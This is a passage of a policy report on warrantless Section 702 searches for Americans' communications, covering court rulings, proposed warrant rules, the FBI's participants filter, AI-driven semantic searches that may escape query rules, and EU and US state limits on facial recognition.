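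That answer is more convincing for a huge archive that nobody has read than for a small file that investigators already use. The Second Circuit drew this distinction and suggested that an FBI search of its own files might be like ordinary police work. Hall thought it made no difference whether an agency had already screened the data. Because the FBI now receives data on only about 3% of Section 702 targets, an appeals court that gave weight to the distinction could uphold many of today's searches.

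### The FISA court's view

The FISA court held in 2024 that searches for Americans do not need a warrant. It applied the same foreign intelligence exception, but to the program as a whole. Because surveillance of foreigners abroad needs no warrant, the court had only to decide whether the program was reasonable. It weighed national security against the loss of privacy, and counted the rules on targeting, searching and minimization together as safeguards. It treated a search as one step in a program that a judge had already approved.

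This reasoning depends on the agencies' compliance. The FISA court found in 2018 that the FBI's procedures were unconstitutional in the way agents applied them, and improper searches continued for years. Even perfect compliance would not settle whether agents had good reason to search for a particular person. The digital rights group EFF (2025) argued in a Second Circuit brief that these searches lack the core safeguards courts look for in electronic surveillance.

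The FISA court knows far more about the program than a trial judge can. Hall complained that the government had largely failed to identify its search terms or what the searches found. She wrote that a fuller record might have supported a finding that the searches were reasonable, so her decision rests partly on how poorly the government explained them. The Congressional Research Service reports a contrasting criticism, that the government could easily give reasons next time why a warrant would have slowed it down.

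Lawfare writes that Hall's conclusion "stands alone". In 2014 a federal court in Oregon held that searching Section 702 data for information about an American was not a separate search, though the Second Circuit was unpersuaded. The Second Circuit heard arguments from the government and Hasbajrami again on April 28, 2026, according to the ACLU (2026). If it upholds Hall's reasoning, the FISA court could continue to approve warrantless searches, while trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont could exclude evidence from those searches.

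### A court-order rule that the FBI never used

Congress has already tried a narrow version of a warrant rule. From 2018 until 2024, FBI agents needed a FISA court order, based on probable cause, before reading the results of some searches for information about Americans. The rule covered only searches that were part of formally opened criminal investigations unrelated to national security and were not designed to find foreign intelligence.

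By September 2023, when the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its second report on Section 702, the FBI had never sought such an order, though a handful of searches had required one. In 2024 RISAA replaced the rule with its ban on searches made solely to find evidence of a crime.

Nobody applied for a warrant under the rule, so its record gives little evidence about whether warrants would be slow or costly. The rule missed almost every search because it exempted any that an agent described as looking for foreign intelligence, and agents described nearly all their searches that way. In the few cases where the rule did apply, agents had to recognize this themselves, and they did not. A broader warrant rule with an exception for foreign intelligence would probably have the same result.

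### Speed, victims and early leads

Officials object that warrants take too long. Kash Patel testified at his confirmation hearing for FBI director that having to get one in real time would be incompatible with protecting Americans. The usual FISA process is slow, since the government must normally send the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling.

FISA also has an emergency procedure, however, which lets the Attorney General authorize surveillance at once, tell a judge and apply for an order within seven days. Hall pointed out that the government had used this procedure against Hasbajrami in September 2011, after months of searching without a warrant. A similar rule for searches would answer most of the objection about speed.

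An emergency exception would not help an agent who has too little evidence, because the Attorney General must still find that the facts would justify an order. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence says agencies often search for information about an American as the first step in assessing a possible threat, before they have probable cause. If a tip connects a Chicago phone number to a foreign bomb-maker, the FBI may want to know whether the two have exchanged messages before it knows anything else about the number's owner.

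This is the strongest objection to a warrant, and no exception fully removes it. Supporters reply that a warrant is meant to stop searches based on a hunch. The FBI could first investigate the number in other ways, such as by demanding the phone company's records. That would protect the many people who turn out to have done nothing, but it would sometimes delay or prevent the discovery of a real threat. The known examples of useful searches do not show how often that would happen, since few public accounts describe what agents could have learned without them.

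If a warrant rule required the FBI to show that the target of a search was an agent of a foreign power, the FBI could never meet it when searching for victims, such as a company whose network Russian hackers have entered, because the company is not suspected of anything. Under the ordinary police standard, the FBI would have to show only that the company's messages probably contained evidence of a crime, which it often could.

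An amendment the House considered in April 2024 included exceptions meant to address these objections. Agents could search without a warrant to prevent an imminent death or serious injury, or if the person consented. They could also search for the technical signature of malicious software to find its targets. Together, these exceptions would cover many searches for victims. Consent is less useful when the FBI suspects that a foreign spy is cultivating someone but does not know whether that person is a victim or a recruit, because asking might warn the spy.

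### How many applications would the court receive?

The government told Hall that the FISA court would face "a staggering burden" if every search needed a warrant. That description would have been too mild for 2021, when the FBI ran nearly 3 million searches for Americans. The 2025 total of 7,413 is more manageable, but it is still 29 times the 257 applications the court received that year for individual surveillance and search orders. The court would have to decide about 30 applications each working day instead of about one.

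The effect of a warrant rule depends largely on when it applies. Three bills in the current Congress (S. 3893, S. 4082 and H.R. 7901) would require a warrant to access Americans' information under Section 702. If an agent can run a search without a warrant and needs one only to read the results, no judge reviews the searches that return nothing. Many searches seem to return nothing, though nobody has published the share.

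The table shows how three versions of the rule would have affected the FBI in 2025. The share in the middle row is an assumption.

| When the FBI needs a warrant | Extra applications | Compared with the 257 received |
|---|---|---|
| Before every search for an American | 7,413 | 29 times as many |
| Before reading results, if one search in six finds something the agent wants to read | About 1,240 | 5 times as many |
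| Before a search connected with politics, the media or religion | 839 | 3 times as many |

The court received 1,485 applications in 2016, so either of the two narrower rules would return it to roughly that workload or leave it with less. The estimates are on the high side because one warrant could cover a person's name, phone number and email address, which the FBI counts as separate searches. But they leave out the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, which also search Section 702 data for Americans.

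A warrant rule would probably burden the FBI more than the judges. If one search of stored email needed as many approvals as an individual FISA application, agents would give up many searches, including good ones. A short sworn statement, like the one a police officer gives a magistrate, would take much less work.

A rule limited to sensitive searches looks like the best trade-off. Auditors found few unjustified searches in RISAA's first year, so a judge reviewing every search might have refused very few. Internal approval is least reassuring for searches for politicians and journalists, because the FBI's second most senior official approves them. A judge would still hear only the government's account, and could miss a false statement, as the judges did in the Carter Page case. But an agent who wanted to search for 19,000 campaign donors would have had to explain in writing to an outsider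 why searching for each one was likely to turn up foreign intelligence.

### From a tied vote to a lapse

The House amendment failed in April 2024 on a vote of 212 to 212. Congress then passed RISAA, which renewed Section 702 until April 2026 without a warrant rule. Marquis (2025) suggested that Hall's ruling might encourage Congress to add one at the next renewal.

Congress could not agree on how to renew Section 702. It put off the deadline a few weeks at a time, which Guariglia (2026) complained about in *The 702 Ultimatum*. President Trump, who had once called on Congress to "KILL FISA", now wanted the law renewed unchanged. According to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026), Democrats who might have voted for an extension refused after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting Director of National Intelligence.

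Seven Republican senators also voted against renewal on June 5, and nineteen House Republicans voted against an extension on June 11 (Silverio 2026, *Democrat Pushes GOP Leadership To Renew Warrantless Spying*). The law lapsed at the end of June 12. Many of the Democrats who caused the lapse were objecting to Pulte, so it was not a clear victory for the warrant rule.

Collection has continued because FISA lets it run until the court's latest yearly approval ends, even if the law itself expires. The court gave that approval in March 2026, and it lasts until March 17, 2027. Companies must still hand over messages. Some lawmakers feared that a company would challenge this requirement and stop cooperating during the case, but McDaniel found that advocates on all sides expected such a challenge to fail.

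Pulte's temporary appointment ended when the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director, but the Democrats remained divided. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said in July that he still would not support renewal. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, supported renewal without a warrant rule.

In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the Congress that meets in January. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants the outgoing Congress to renew Section 702 before then. Baratta reports that Himes expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defense bill. *Jim Himes Betrays Dems by Endorsing Trump’s Surveillance Agenda* (2026), from the campaign group Demand Progress, accuses Himes of helping Trump avoid privacy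 reforms. Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant rule for years, told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform.

Wyden's side now benefits from delay. If Congress has not acted by March 17, the government will again need individual orders for foreign targets, and the Congressional Research Service thinks it would probably also need them to search stored data for information about Americans. Supporters of Section 702 would then face a stricter requirement than the warrant rule they have resisted, without that rule's exceptions for consent or malicious software.

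### Messages and people outside the rule

A warrant requirement for searching Section 702 data would not apply to messages that the NSA collects overseas under Executive Order 12333. If the professor in Ohio emailed a foreign official, the NSA could obtain the email from the official's email company or copy it from a cable abroad. An analyst would need a warrant to search for the first copy but not the second, which would give agencies a reason to rely more on data collected under the executive order.

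The rule would also not cover agents who read a foreign official's mail message by message, because they would not be searching for an American. The government would still incidentally collect an unknown number of Americans' messages under Section 702.

The rule would not protect non-Americans, and agents could search for any foreign target as before. The Second Circuit wrote that the Fourth Amendment's protections for foreigners abroad, "if any, are minimal". A rule limited to U.S. persons would also exclude a foreign student living in Ohio who is not a permanent resident, even though the student is as much within the FBI's reach as the professor.

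### Data that the government buys

The largest gap may be data that agencies buy from commercial brokers. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. In June 2026, the Court extended this to even short periods of location history in Chatrie v. United States. It reasoned that a brief record could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*.

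The government argues that these rulings apply only when it compels a company to produce records. On this view, an agency can buy location data collected by phone apps as any other customer would, without a warrant, a court order or even a subpoena.

Carpenter gives some support to each side. The Court called the government's "acquisition" of the records a search and stressed how much they revealed, which is the same whether the government demands or buys them. But it also relied on the fact that people who carry a phone cannot avoid creating cell tower records. A person can choose not to install a weather app, and the broker sells the data willingly. The better reading is probably that a purchase can invade privacy just as much as a demand, but neither ruling decided the question.

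Just Security cites press reports that U.S. Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing history. AI makes such purchases more useful because it can combine scattered records into a profile of one person.

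Under a 2024 policy framework, intelligence agencies must take extra care with "sensitive" purchased data, but the framework does not list location tracking as sensitive. Each agency decides for itself whether a dataset holds a "substantial" amount of Americans' personal information and, if so, which safeguards to apply. No outsider has to approve the purchase or later searches of the data.

In 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate never took it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026. House Republicans Thomas Massie and Lauren Boebert introduced the Surveillance Accountability Act in April 2026. According to Silverio, it would make federal law enforcement show probable cause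 before accessing Americans' private digital data. If the bill binds only law enforcement, the military could keep buying such data.

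## What counts as a search when AI does the searching?

An FBI agent who runs a query for information about an American must give a reason, get approval and leave a record for auditors. A warrant rule for searches would also take effect when the agent runs a query. If software lets the agent reach the American's messages without a query, none of these safeguards applies and the published counts omit the search. Whether an action counts as a query has depended on how engineers built the software and how government lawyers classified it. Searches with one FBI tool fell outside the rules for years for this reason, and AI that searches by meaning could put far more searches outside them.

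### The FBI's participants filter

Since 2014 the FBI's main system for storing FISA data has had a "participants filter". After running a search, an agent could open a list of people who had been in contact with surveillance targets, pick one and read that person's messages. The list also showed how often each person appeared in the results.

Suppose an agent searched for the foreign official's account. Because the official is not American, the agent needed no lawyer's approval at most field offices. The results might include thousands of messages from hundreds of people. The agent could use a filter to pick the professor in Ohio from the list and read only the professor's messages. Under RISAA, the agent would have needed a written reason and approval from a supervisor or a lawyer to type the professor's address into the search box, but needed neither to use the filter, and the system kept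 no record of the choice.

The FBI built the filter before Congress defined "query" in 2018 and before the rules on reasons and approvals existed. It thought of the filter as a way to sort results that the agent already had. Justice Department reviewers questioned this during a field office visit in August 2024. In February 2025 the department told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that each time an agent picked a participant, the software ran a new search of the raw data with that person's account as the search term.

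The statute defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" stored communications. A filter that hid some of the messages already on the screen might not fit that definition, even if the agent read the same emails as a result. The professor's protection therefore depended on whether the filter retrieved messages or hid them, which the agent probably could not see.

The FBI switched the filter off at the department's direction. Later in 2025, it turned on a rebuilt version that records each use as a search and prompts the agent for the usual information.

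Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board think the risk to privacy was probably minimal because, with rare exceptions, the agent had already retrieved the same messages in the first search. The Justice Department thought that most of the filtered searches, though not necessarily all, would have met the FBI's test if the first search did. It found no sign that agents had used the filter for improper searches about Americans, but this is weak evidence because it had no historical data to check.

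The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a fact sheet from a law and policy institute that favors a warrant rule, calls the same facts an evasion of RISAA. The FBI did not count, approve or audit these searches as the law required. The fact sheet concludes that the true number of searches for Americans in 2024 probably cannot be known and that the reported improvement in compliance cannot be taken at face value.

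The board's staff are right that the filter gave agents access to few new messages. But it made turning an inquiry about a foreigner into one about an American much easier, and the rules on U.S.-person queries are supposed to control that step. "Evasion" suggests intent, and there is no public evidence of that. The filter is older than the rules, and the Justice Department reported the problem itself.

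The Brennan Center's point about the numbers is stronger. The FBI's total of 5,518 searches for 2024 is a minimum because it leaves out uses of the filter. Earlier totals left them out too, so the steep fall in searches is misleading only if agents began to rely on the filter more. They had a reason to do so once ordinary searches required more paperwork, but nobody can now find out whether they did.

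### The secret ruling of March 2026

The FISA court addressed filters again on March 17, 2026, when it approved Section 702 collection for another year. The government has kept the ruling secret. According to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026), the court found problems with "filtering tools" that agencies used to narrow down Section 702 data without specifically searching for someone, which kept the activity hidden from oversight. The Brennan Center, citing newspaper reports, says the FBI had been using another filter like the one it switched off, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. The NSA and the CIA reportedly had similar tools.

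According to *Senators* (2026), an article on the website VPNLab.io, the New York Times reported in April that the court had treated the filters as searches of Americans and ordered the agencies to rebuild them. The Times reportedly relied on unclassified talking points from the administration, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own violations. The VPNLab.io article also cites Senator Alex Padilla as saying that the Justice Department is appealing the parts of the ruling that limit its filters.

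Senator Ron Wyden has also warned about a secret legal interpretation of Section 702. Some reports have confused the two matters, but Mother Jones' sources say his warning concerns a different classified opinion.

The administration has missed several dates for publishing the March ruling. In April the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed to ask for its release within 15 days. Senator Wyden won that concession during the fight over a short extension of the law, The Intercept (2026) reported. The administration ignored the request, according to his office's *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*. The law gives the government 180 days to publish significant opinions of the court. That period ended on September 13, as Baratta (2026) noted at the time in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify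 FISA Court Opinion*.

In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded the names of the officials responsible for the delay. EPIC sued the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for the ruling on November 24, and the government had not released it by early December. Most of the public, and anyone outside government who designs rules for AI, therefore cannot read the court's most recent explanation of when a filter becomes a search.

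### Sorting without searching

People operated the FBI's filter by hand, but the FISA court's 2023 and 2024 rulings dealt with software that sorts intercepted messages before anyone asks for them.

In 2023 the NSA changed its procedures so that "processing" would not count as a query. The new definition, given in *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, covers converting raw data into readable form and any "machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" it. An action is no longer processing if it presents information for a person to inspect, or if a machine, without human inspection, produces information and makes "affirmative use" of it for an investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention.

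FISA contains no exception for processing, but the court accepted one. It reasoned that a query always retrieves something, and that data a machine has only sorted affects no one until a person or program retrieves or uses it. The court did not think a human reader was essential. If a program put an American on a no-fly list by itself, that person would be harmed even if no official had read a message.

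The court also considered an NSA system that automatically builds small datasets out of a larger pool. Analysts still had to submit a query to see their contents, and the small datasets were less likely to contain information about Americans. The court thought this processing might even improve privacy, which is plausible because an analyst who searches a well-chosen subset will come across fewer strangers' emails.

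In 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that mines Section 702 data as soon as it arrives. An analyst must choose to use the tool when submitting a query and sees only results related to the query's terms. The CIA's procedures had no exception for processing, but the court found the tool similar enough to the NSA's to apply the same reasoning.

Judge Walton took a different approach in 2009, treating the NSA's automatic comparison of phone records with its alert list as a forbidden search in itself. Under the NSA's 2023 definition, a similar comparison might count as processing until it alerted someone. The two rulings do not formally conflict, because they applied different rules, but the newer one lets agencies automate much more.

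A machine can also run searches without anyone justifying each one. In a March 2025 opinion, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described an NSA system that could automatically search Section 702 data for the email addresses and phone numbers the agency was already monitoring under Executive Order 12333. Nobody confirmed that each search met the legal test. The executive order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does, so a proper target under the order might not justify a search under Section 702.

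The government replied that other policies limited the NSA's targets under the order so tightly that every search would have a proper purpose. It also warned that suspending the automatic searches would "significantly degrade" the agency's ability to produce complete intelligence. The court did not think the government had fully supported its conclusion and demanded more information. An agency that let AI agents choose their own searches would probably make the same argument, that one general policy can justify every search.

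### Searching by name and searching by meaning

A traditional search engine keeps an index that lists which documents contain each word. An agent who enters the professor's email address gets the messages listed under that address. This search is a U.S.-person query, so the extra rules apply.

A language model can instead compare the meaning of the agent's question with the meaning of each stored message and return the closest matches. Suppose the agent asks, "Who is organizing a protest against the official's visit?" The professor has emailed the official's assistant, who is also a target: "We'll be outside the hotel at noon on Saturday with banners." The system may return this email near the top of its results even though the email does not contain the word "protest" and the agent has never heard of the professor.

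The agent still ran a query, so the three-part test applies, and an auditor might well decide that the question about a protest fails it. But the agent did not enter a term tied to an American, so the search would probably not go through the approval process for U.S.-person queries. It would also fall outside the Justice Department's review, which covers every U.S.-person query. FBI auditors check only samples of other searches.

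Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, from which the protest example is adapted, argues that a model can avoid the limits on searching for particular Americans by searching through everyone's messages at once. The model could also write and refine its own search terms, so a government agent who asked one question might set off dozens of searches without choosing any of the terms.

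### Is human observability the right test?

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* proposes a test it calls human observability. Under this test, a court should examine an automated system more closely if the system, by itself, makes protected information visible outside the system. If the information stays inside, the processing does not intrude on anyone's privacy, however complicated it is.

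The proposal builds on law professor Orin Kerr's view that a digital search should be judged by what it ultimately reveals to a person. Kerr excludes AI searches from that analysis because it is hard to explain how a model reaches its results. The note argues that a court doesn't need to understand how the model works internally if it can observe the inputs and outputs. The test also covers the automated no-fly list, because people can observe that someone is on it.

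This test is useful for the participants filter. Whether the software ran a new search or rearranged the results of an old one would not matter, because either way the agent would see the professor's messages on their own. The test would also cover the question about the protest, since the answer brings the professor to an agent's attention.

The note also concludes that AI probably cannot run Section 702 queries by itself, because each query needs a factual reason that predates any access to the data. That obstacle does not look permanent, since a model could first read the case file, as a human agent does, and write a reason based on it. But the model's reasons might be poor, and there could be too many for people to check.

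The greater concern in Just Security is that the limits on keeping and sharing data depend on human work being slow. Agencies must generally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, but may keep it longer for a foreign intelligence purpose if a senior official approves. Analysts could never write a justification for every message. A model could draft millions, and an official who received them in bulk might sign them without reading closely. Analysts might also mark more material as valuable in the hope that a model would later find a use for it.

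The FBI has already had a small problem of this kind without advanced AI. Its FISA system automatically marked some items, including emails that it classed as empty. The deletion software could treat any marked item as reviewed by a person, which allowed the FBI to keep it longer. Some of the "empty" emails contained information, for example in their headers. In October 2024, the FBI switched off the alert that marked these emails, but it could not tell which marks people had made and which were automatic. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court thought the effect on privacy was probably small, because the items contained little data.

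Observability is a poor test for that situation because a label that no analyst sees can keep an American's email in the database for years. The NSA's definition of processing includes labeling. A court could call the label an "affirmative use" of the data, but that term covers only uses for investigation, analysis or prevention, and storage does not obviously fit.

Masking has a different weakness, which is that a model with access to enough reports might infer a masked name from details such as a job, a city and the date of a trip. Nobody would have to request the name, and the yearly count of revealed identities would not include it. Observability handles this case fairly well if the rule treats an inferred name like a name in the original message.

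The inference could also be wrong. Language models sometimes invent facts, and Just Security points out that it is hard to measure how well they predict threats. If a model flags the professor and no attack follows, nobody can be sure whether the model was mistaken or something prevented the attack. An analyst who trusts the inference may open an investigation of the wrong person, who will probably never learn why.

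These problems are worse for data collected under Executive Order 12333, which lets agencies collect in bulk under rules that no court reviews. In one program, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. The FBI has no specific rules for searching such data for information about Americans, only a general requirement to act lawfully and for a valid purpose. Purchased data raises the same problems.

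### A million searches

Even a system that classified every search correctly would have to deal with the number of searches. In the first year after RISAA, 1.34% of the FBI's searches for Americans broke the rules, based on the compliance rate the board's staff reported. At that rate, a million searches by AI agents would include 13,400 improper ones, nearly twice the total number of searches for Americans that the FBI reported in 2025. One program running a search every second would reach a million in less than twelve days.

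The figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Many of the FBI's violations were typing mistakes or missing approvals, which software can largely prevent. Only about 0.2% of the searches lacked a sufficient factual basis. At that rate, a million searches would include roughly 2,000 such cases.

But machines can also make mistakes that people would not. Twenty human agents who misunderstand a rule will probably do so in different ways, while twenty copies of one model may all make the same error. The FBI's batch searches had a similar weakness, because one bad decision could affect thousands of people.

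Justice Department lawyers reviewed about 9,000 searches that year, and a million would be about 110 times as many. They could estimate the error rate well by checking a random sample, but the sample could easily miss a single improper search for a judge or a senator, which may do more harm than thousands of typing mistakes. To keep improper searches at about 120, as in the first year after RISAA, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.012%.

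### What should trigger the rule?

A rule written for AI should apply when a system produces output about an identifiable person, no matter what the agent typed. It should also apply when a system uses information about that person without showing it to anyone, such as by adding the person to a watchlist or extending how long an agency keeps the data. The table compares this with a rule that applies when an agent types a name or address.

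| What happens | Rule based on a typed identifier | Rule based on output or use |
|---|---|---|
| An agent types the professor's address | Applies | Applies |
| An agent picks the professor from a list of participants | Depends on the software | Applies |
| An agent asks who is organizing a protest, and the answer names the professor | Probably does not apply | Applies |
| A model infers the professor's name from masked reports | Does not apply | Applies |
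| Software sorts messages by topic and shows nobody | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Software marks the professor's email so that the agency keeps it longer | Does not apply | Applies |

The word "identifiable" matters because a model can describe someone precisely without giving a name. "A chemistry professor in Columbus who wrote to the official in May" may fit only one person.

If the rule covered every message that mentions an American, agents would need approval constantly, since a foreign official's mailbox may contain hundreds of such messages. A more workable rule would require approval when the AI's output singles someone out, by naming them in an answer, ranking them as a suspect or gathering their messages in one place. Its weakness is that agents could still read the official's mail one message at a time without approval, as they can now.

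Approval would also have to come before the agent sees the result. The system could report that it had found a match and withhold the identifying details until someone approved their release. To do this, it would have to identify who might be American. FBI agents often got that wrong when they labeled searches, and the NSA presumes that a person abroad is foreign if it cannot tell. For AI output, it would be safer to presume that an unidentified person is American until someone has checked. That would delay some legitimate work, especially when most people in the results are foreign.

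## Which laws already require a judge's approval for AI surveillance?

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest, requiring police to get approval from a court or an independent authority before they use live facial recognition in a public place. A few American states require a judge's approval for some uses of facial recognition, but no federal statute does. Because these laws cover faces and not messages, none of them applies if a language model reads the Ohio professor's email and identifies the professor as a protest organizer.

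### Live facial recognition in Europe

A live facial recognition system turns every face that passes the camera into a set of numbers and compares it with pictures of people the police are looking for. It alerts an officer if two faces are similar enough.

*Article 5* of the AI Act has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in publicly accessible places since February 2025, with some exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to someone's life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in certain listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. These exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law allowing them, and that law can be stricter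 than the Act.

Police must submit a reasoned request for each use. The court or authority may approve it only if "objective evidence or clear indications" show that the use is necessary and proportionate, and must limit the duration, area and number of people covered to what is strictly necessary. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

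In an emergency, police can switch the system on first and request approval within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. Article 5 sets a deadline for the request but not for the decision, so the system could run for days if the authority is slow. Deleting the data also can't undo an arrest, and it may destroy records that a wrongly stopped person would need for a complaint.

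Police must report every use to the national data protection authority and to the body that supervises AI products. Those bodies then send the European Commission yearly figures, including how many requests the courts or authorities decided and the results. These figures should make it possible to calculate an approval rate for Europe like the FISA court's. That rate will have the same weakness unless it also counts requests that police withdrew after a warning.

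In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, member states said they lacked practical experience with the regulation's bans. The rules for enforcing the bans took effect only on August 2, 2026.

### Prague's airport permit

Police at Prague's airport switched off their live facial recognition system in August 2025, after years of use, because Czech law now required permission from a court's presiding judge, according to Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules*. They applied in December, and the High Court in Prague approved the system that month. It has since come back into use, according to *A push back to Czech football club‘s plan to install facial recognition*, from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups.

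The application divided the airport into two zones, one past the security or border checks and one open to the public, where the system would identify people only in selected spots. According to *Povolení kamerového systému s identifikací osob na letišti* (2026), an article by two Czech lawyers on epravo.cz, the court thought that more physical checks and random stops would intrude on travelers more than the cameras would. It also called the permit's time limit a key safeguard against permanent, routine use.

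The length of the permit is secret, as are the number and location of the cameras. Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026) reports that a permit can last up to 12 months. The police must then apply again, and the court will consider how well the system has worked.

danovky.cz's *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court* describes the decision as the first practical use of Article 5, though police in Frankfurt had started live recognition five months earlier. It is still a revealing case, because the permit looks more like a Section 702 certification than a warrant. The court approved the places, the purposes and the safeguards. It did not approve a search for a named person, and the police manage the database of faces that the cameras look for.

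Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric surveillance, objected to this when the Czech law was still a draft. The interior ministry had said a court could authorize "predefined categories of persons", but the campaign argued that the AI Act requires approval for each specific person. The campaign's reading fits the text well, since Article 5 allows live recognition only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual" and requires approval for "each use". But a camera that looks for everyone on a list is not much use if a judge has to rule on each new name. A judge could approve names in batches, which would be slower than the Prague arrangement but would stop the police from choosing the targets themselves.

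### Frankfurt and the people who don't match

The German state of Hesse passed its own law and began testing live recognition in July 2025 in the Bahnhofsviertel, the district around Frankfurt's main station. Police started with six cameras and have added two more locations, according to *Large-scale AI-supported video surveillance in Frankfurt city center* by GFF, a German civil rights group. GFF is suing together with a support center for sex workers. One camera points at the center's entrance, and clients cannot tell when the recognition software is on.

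The lawsuit challenges the state's law as well as the cameras. In GFF's *Klagebegründung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the law's emergency power is looser than Article 5 allows and that its rules on human oversight and reporting are inadequate. They also object that the law leaves officers to decide how similar two faces must be to count as a match.

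That setting can matter as much as the judge's approval. Suppose 50,000 people a day walk past a camera and none of them is wanted. If the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000, the police get five false alerts a day. If an officer loosens the setting until it wrongly matches one in 1,000, they get 50. A judge who approves the search without specifying the setting leaves the police to decide how many innocent people they may stop.

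Hesse's government says it immediately deletes the data of people who don't match, but under German constitutional law, scanning them is still an intrusion. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that automatic license plate checks interfere with a driver's rights even if the police delete the plate at once and the driver never notices. The FISA court has taken nearly the opposite view of software that only sorts intercepted messages. A country that followed the German approach would need a legal basis for the scanning itself, not just for what an analyst sees.

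There is little evidence that the Frankfurt cameras work. The state government's progress report, *Sieben-Punkte-Plan für das Frankfurter Bahnhofsviertel* (Hessische Landesregierung, 2026), mentions a missing girl whom the system identified in October 2025, but does not give the number of approvals, searches or false alerts.

Three other German states have introduced similar bills. Hungary, by contrast, amended its laws in 2025 to let police use facial recognition for every kind of minor infraction, including attending a banned Pride march. Four civil liberties groups argue in EDRi's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* that this breaks EU law. They have a strong case if the police use the system live, because a minor infraction falls far below the four-year threshold.

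### Recorded footage

The rule is weaker for recordings, which police search more often. Under *Article 26* of the Act, as published online by the European Commission, police searching footage for a suspect or convicted person must request approval in advance or within 48 hours. Approval can come from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to court review. Unlike Article 5, Article 26 doesn't explicitly require the authority to be independent, so a government could arguably choose a body inside the executive branch.

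The rule also exempts the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if it is based on verifiable facts linked to the crime. For example, detectives would probably need no approval to run a robber's face from shop camera footage through a database, which is perhaps the most obvious police use of the technology. Svenja Hahn, a German member of the European Parliament, called the final text a loophole and said it differed from the deal negotiators had reached, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*.

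If the request is denied, police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. Police may not run untargeted searches of footage that have no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

None of this applies yet. It was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the EU amended the AI Act in July and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, to December 2, 2027. Until then, the difference between live and recorded footage matters more. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that police can't avoid the live rule by adding a minor delay, but a search of yesterday's recording would fall outside it.

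### Intelligence agencies are exempt

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. A European intelligence agency could therefore run the same software as the Prague police without approval under Article 5, although its own country's law might still require approval.

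The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so if the police use the same system to catch criminals, the Act applies to that use. But the exemption covers the agencies that most resemble the NSA, so Europe's experience with Article 5 will be more useful for understanding policing than for understanding the kind of surveillance that FISA governs. Policing and intelligence work can be hard to separate in practice. According to epravo.cz, the length of the Prague permit is secret partly because of the work of the intelligence services.

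### American states

Washington State's 2020 facial recognition law requires police to get a warrant before using the technology to identify someone in real time or track their movements over time, including through old footage. Police need only a court order to look for a missing person or identify a body, and they need neither a warrant nor a court order in an emergency. A single attempt to match a photograph doesn't count as tracking, so it needs no warrant.

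Massachusetts police need a court order to run a facial recognition search, but the standard is lower than probable cause. They have to show only reasonable grounds to believe that the result would be relevant and material to a criminal investigation. They can search without an order to identify a dead person or when there is a substantial risk of harm. Montana's stricter 2023 law requires a warrant for a facial recognition search in a serious criminal case.

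Washington State requires judges to report each year on the warrants they granted and refused, and Massachusetts requires yearly counts of searches. These figures omit searches that officers never recorded or had someone else run. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that police in Austin and San Francisco, cities that had banned their own officers from using facial recognition, had asked neighboring forces to run searches for them. A state law reduces this problem because it also covers neighboring forces within the state, but officers can still ask a force in another state.

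These laws may not last, because in March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to override state AI laws. *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework*, published in The Regulatory Review, reports that the administration's four-page framework never mentions the Fourth Amendment and would not replace the state laws with any federal limit on police use of AI.

### The federal rules

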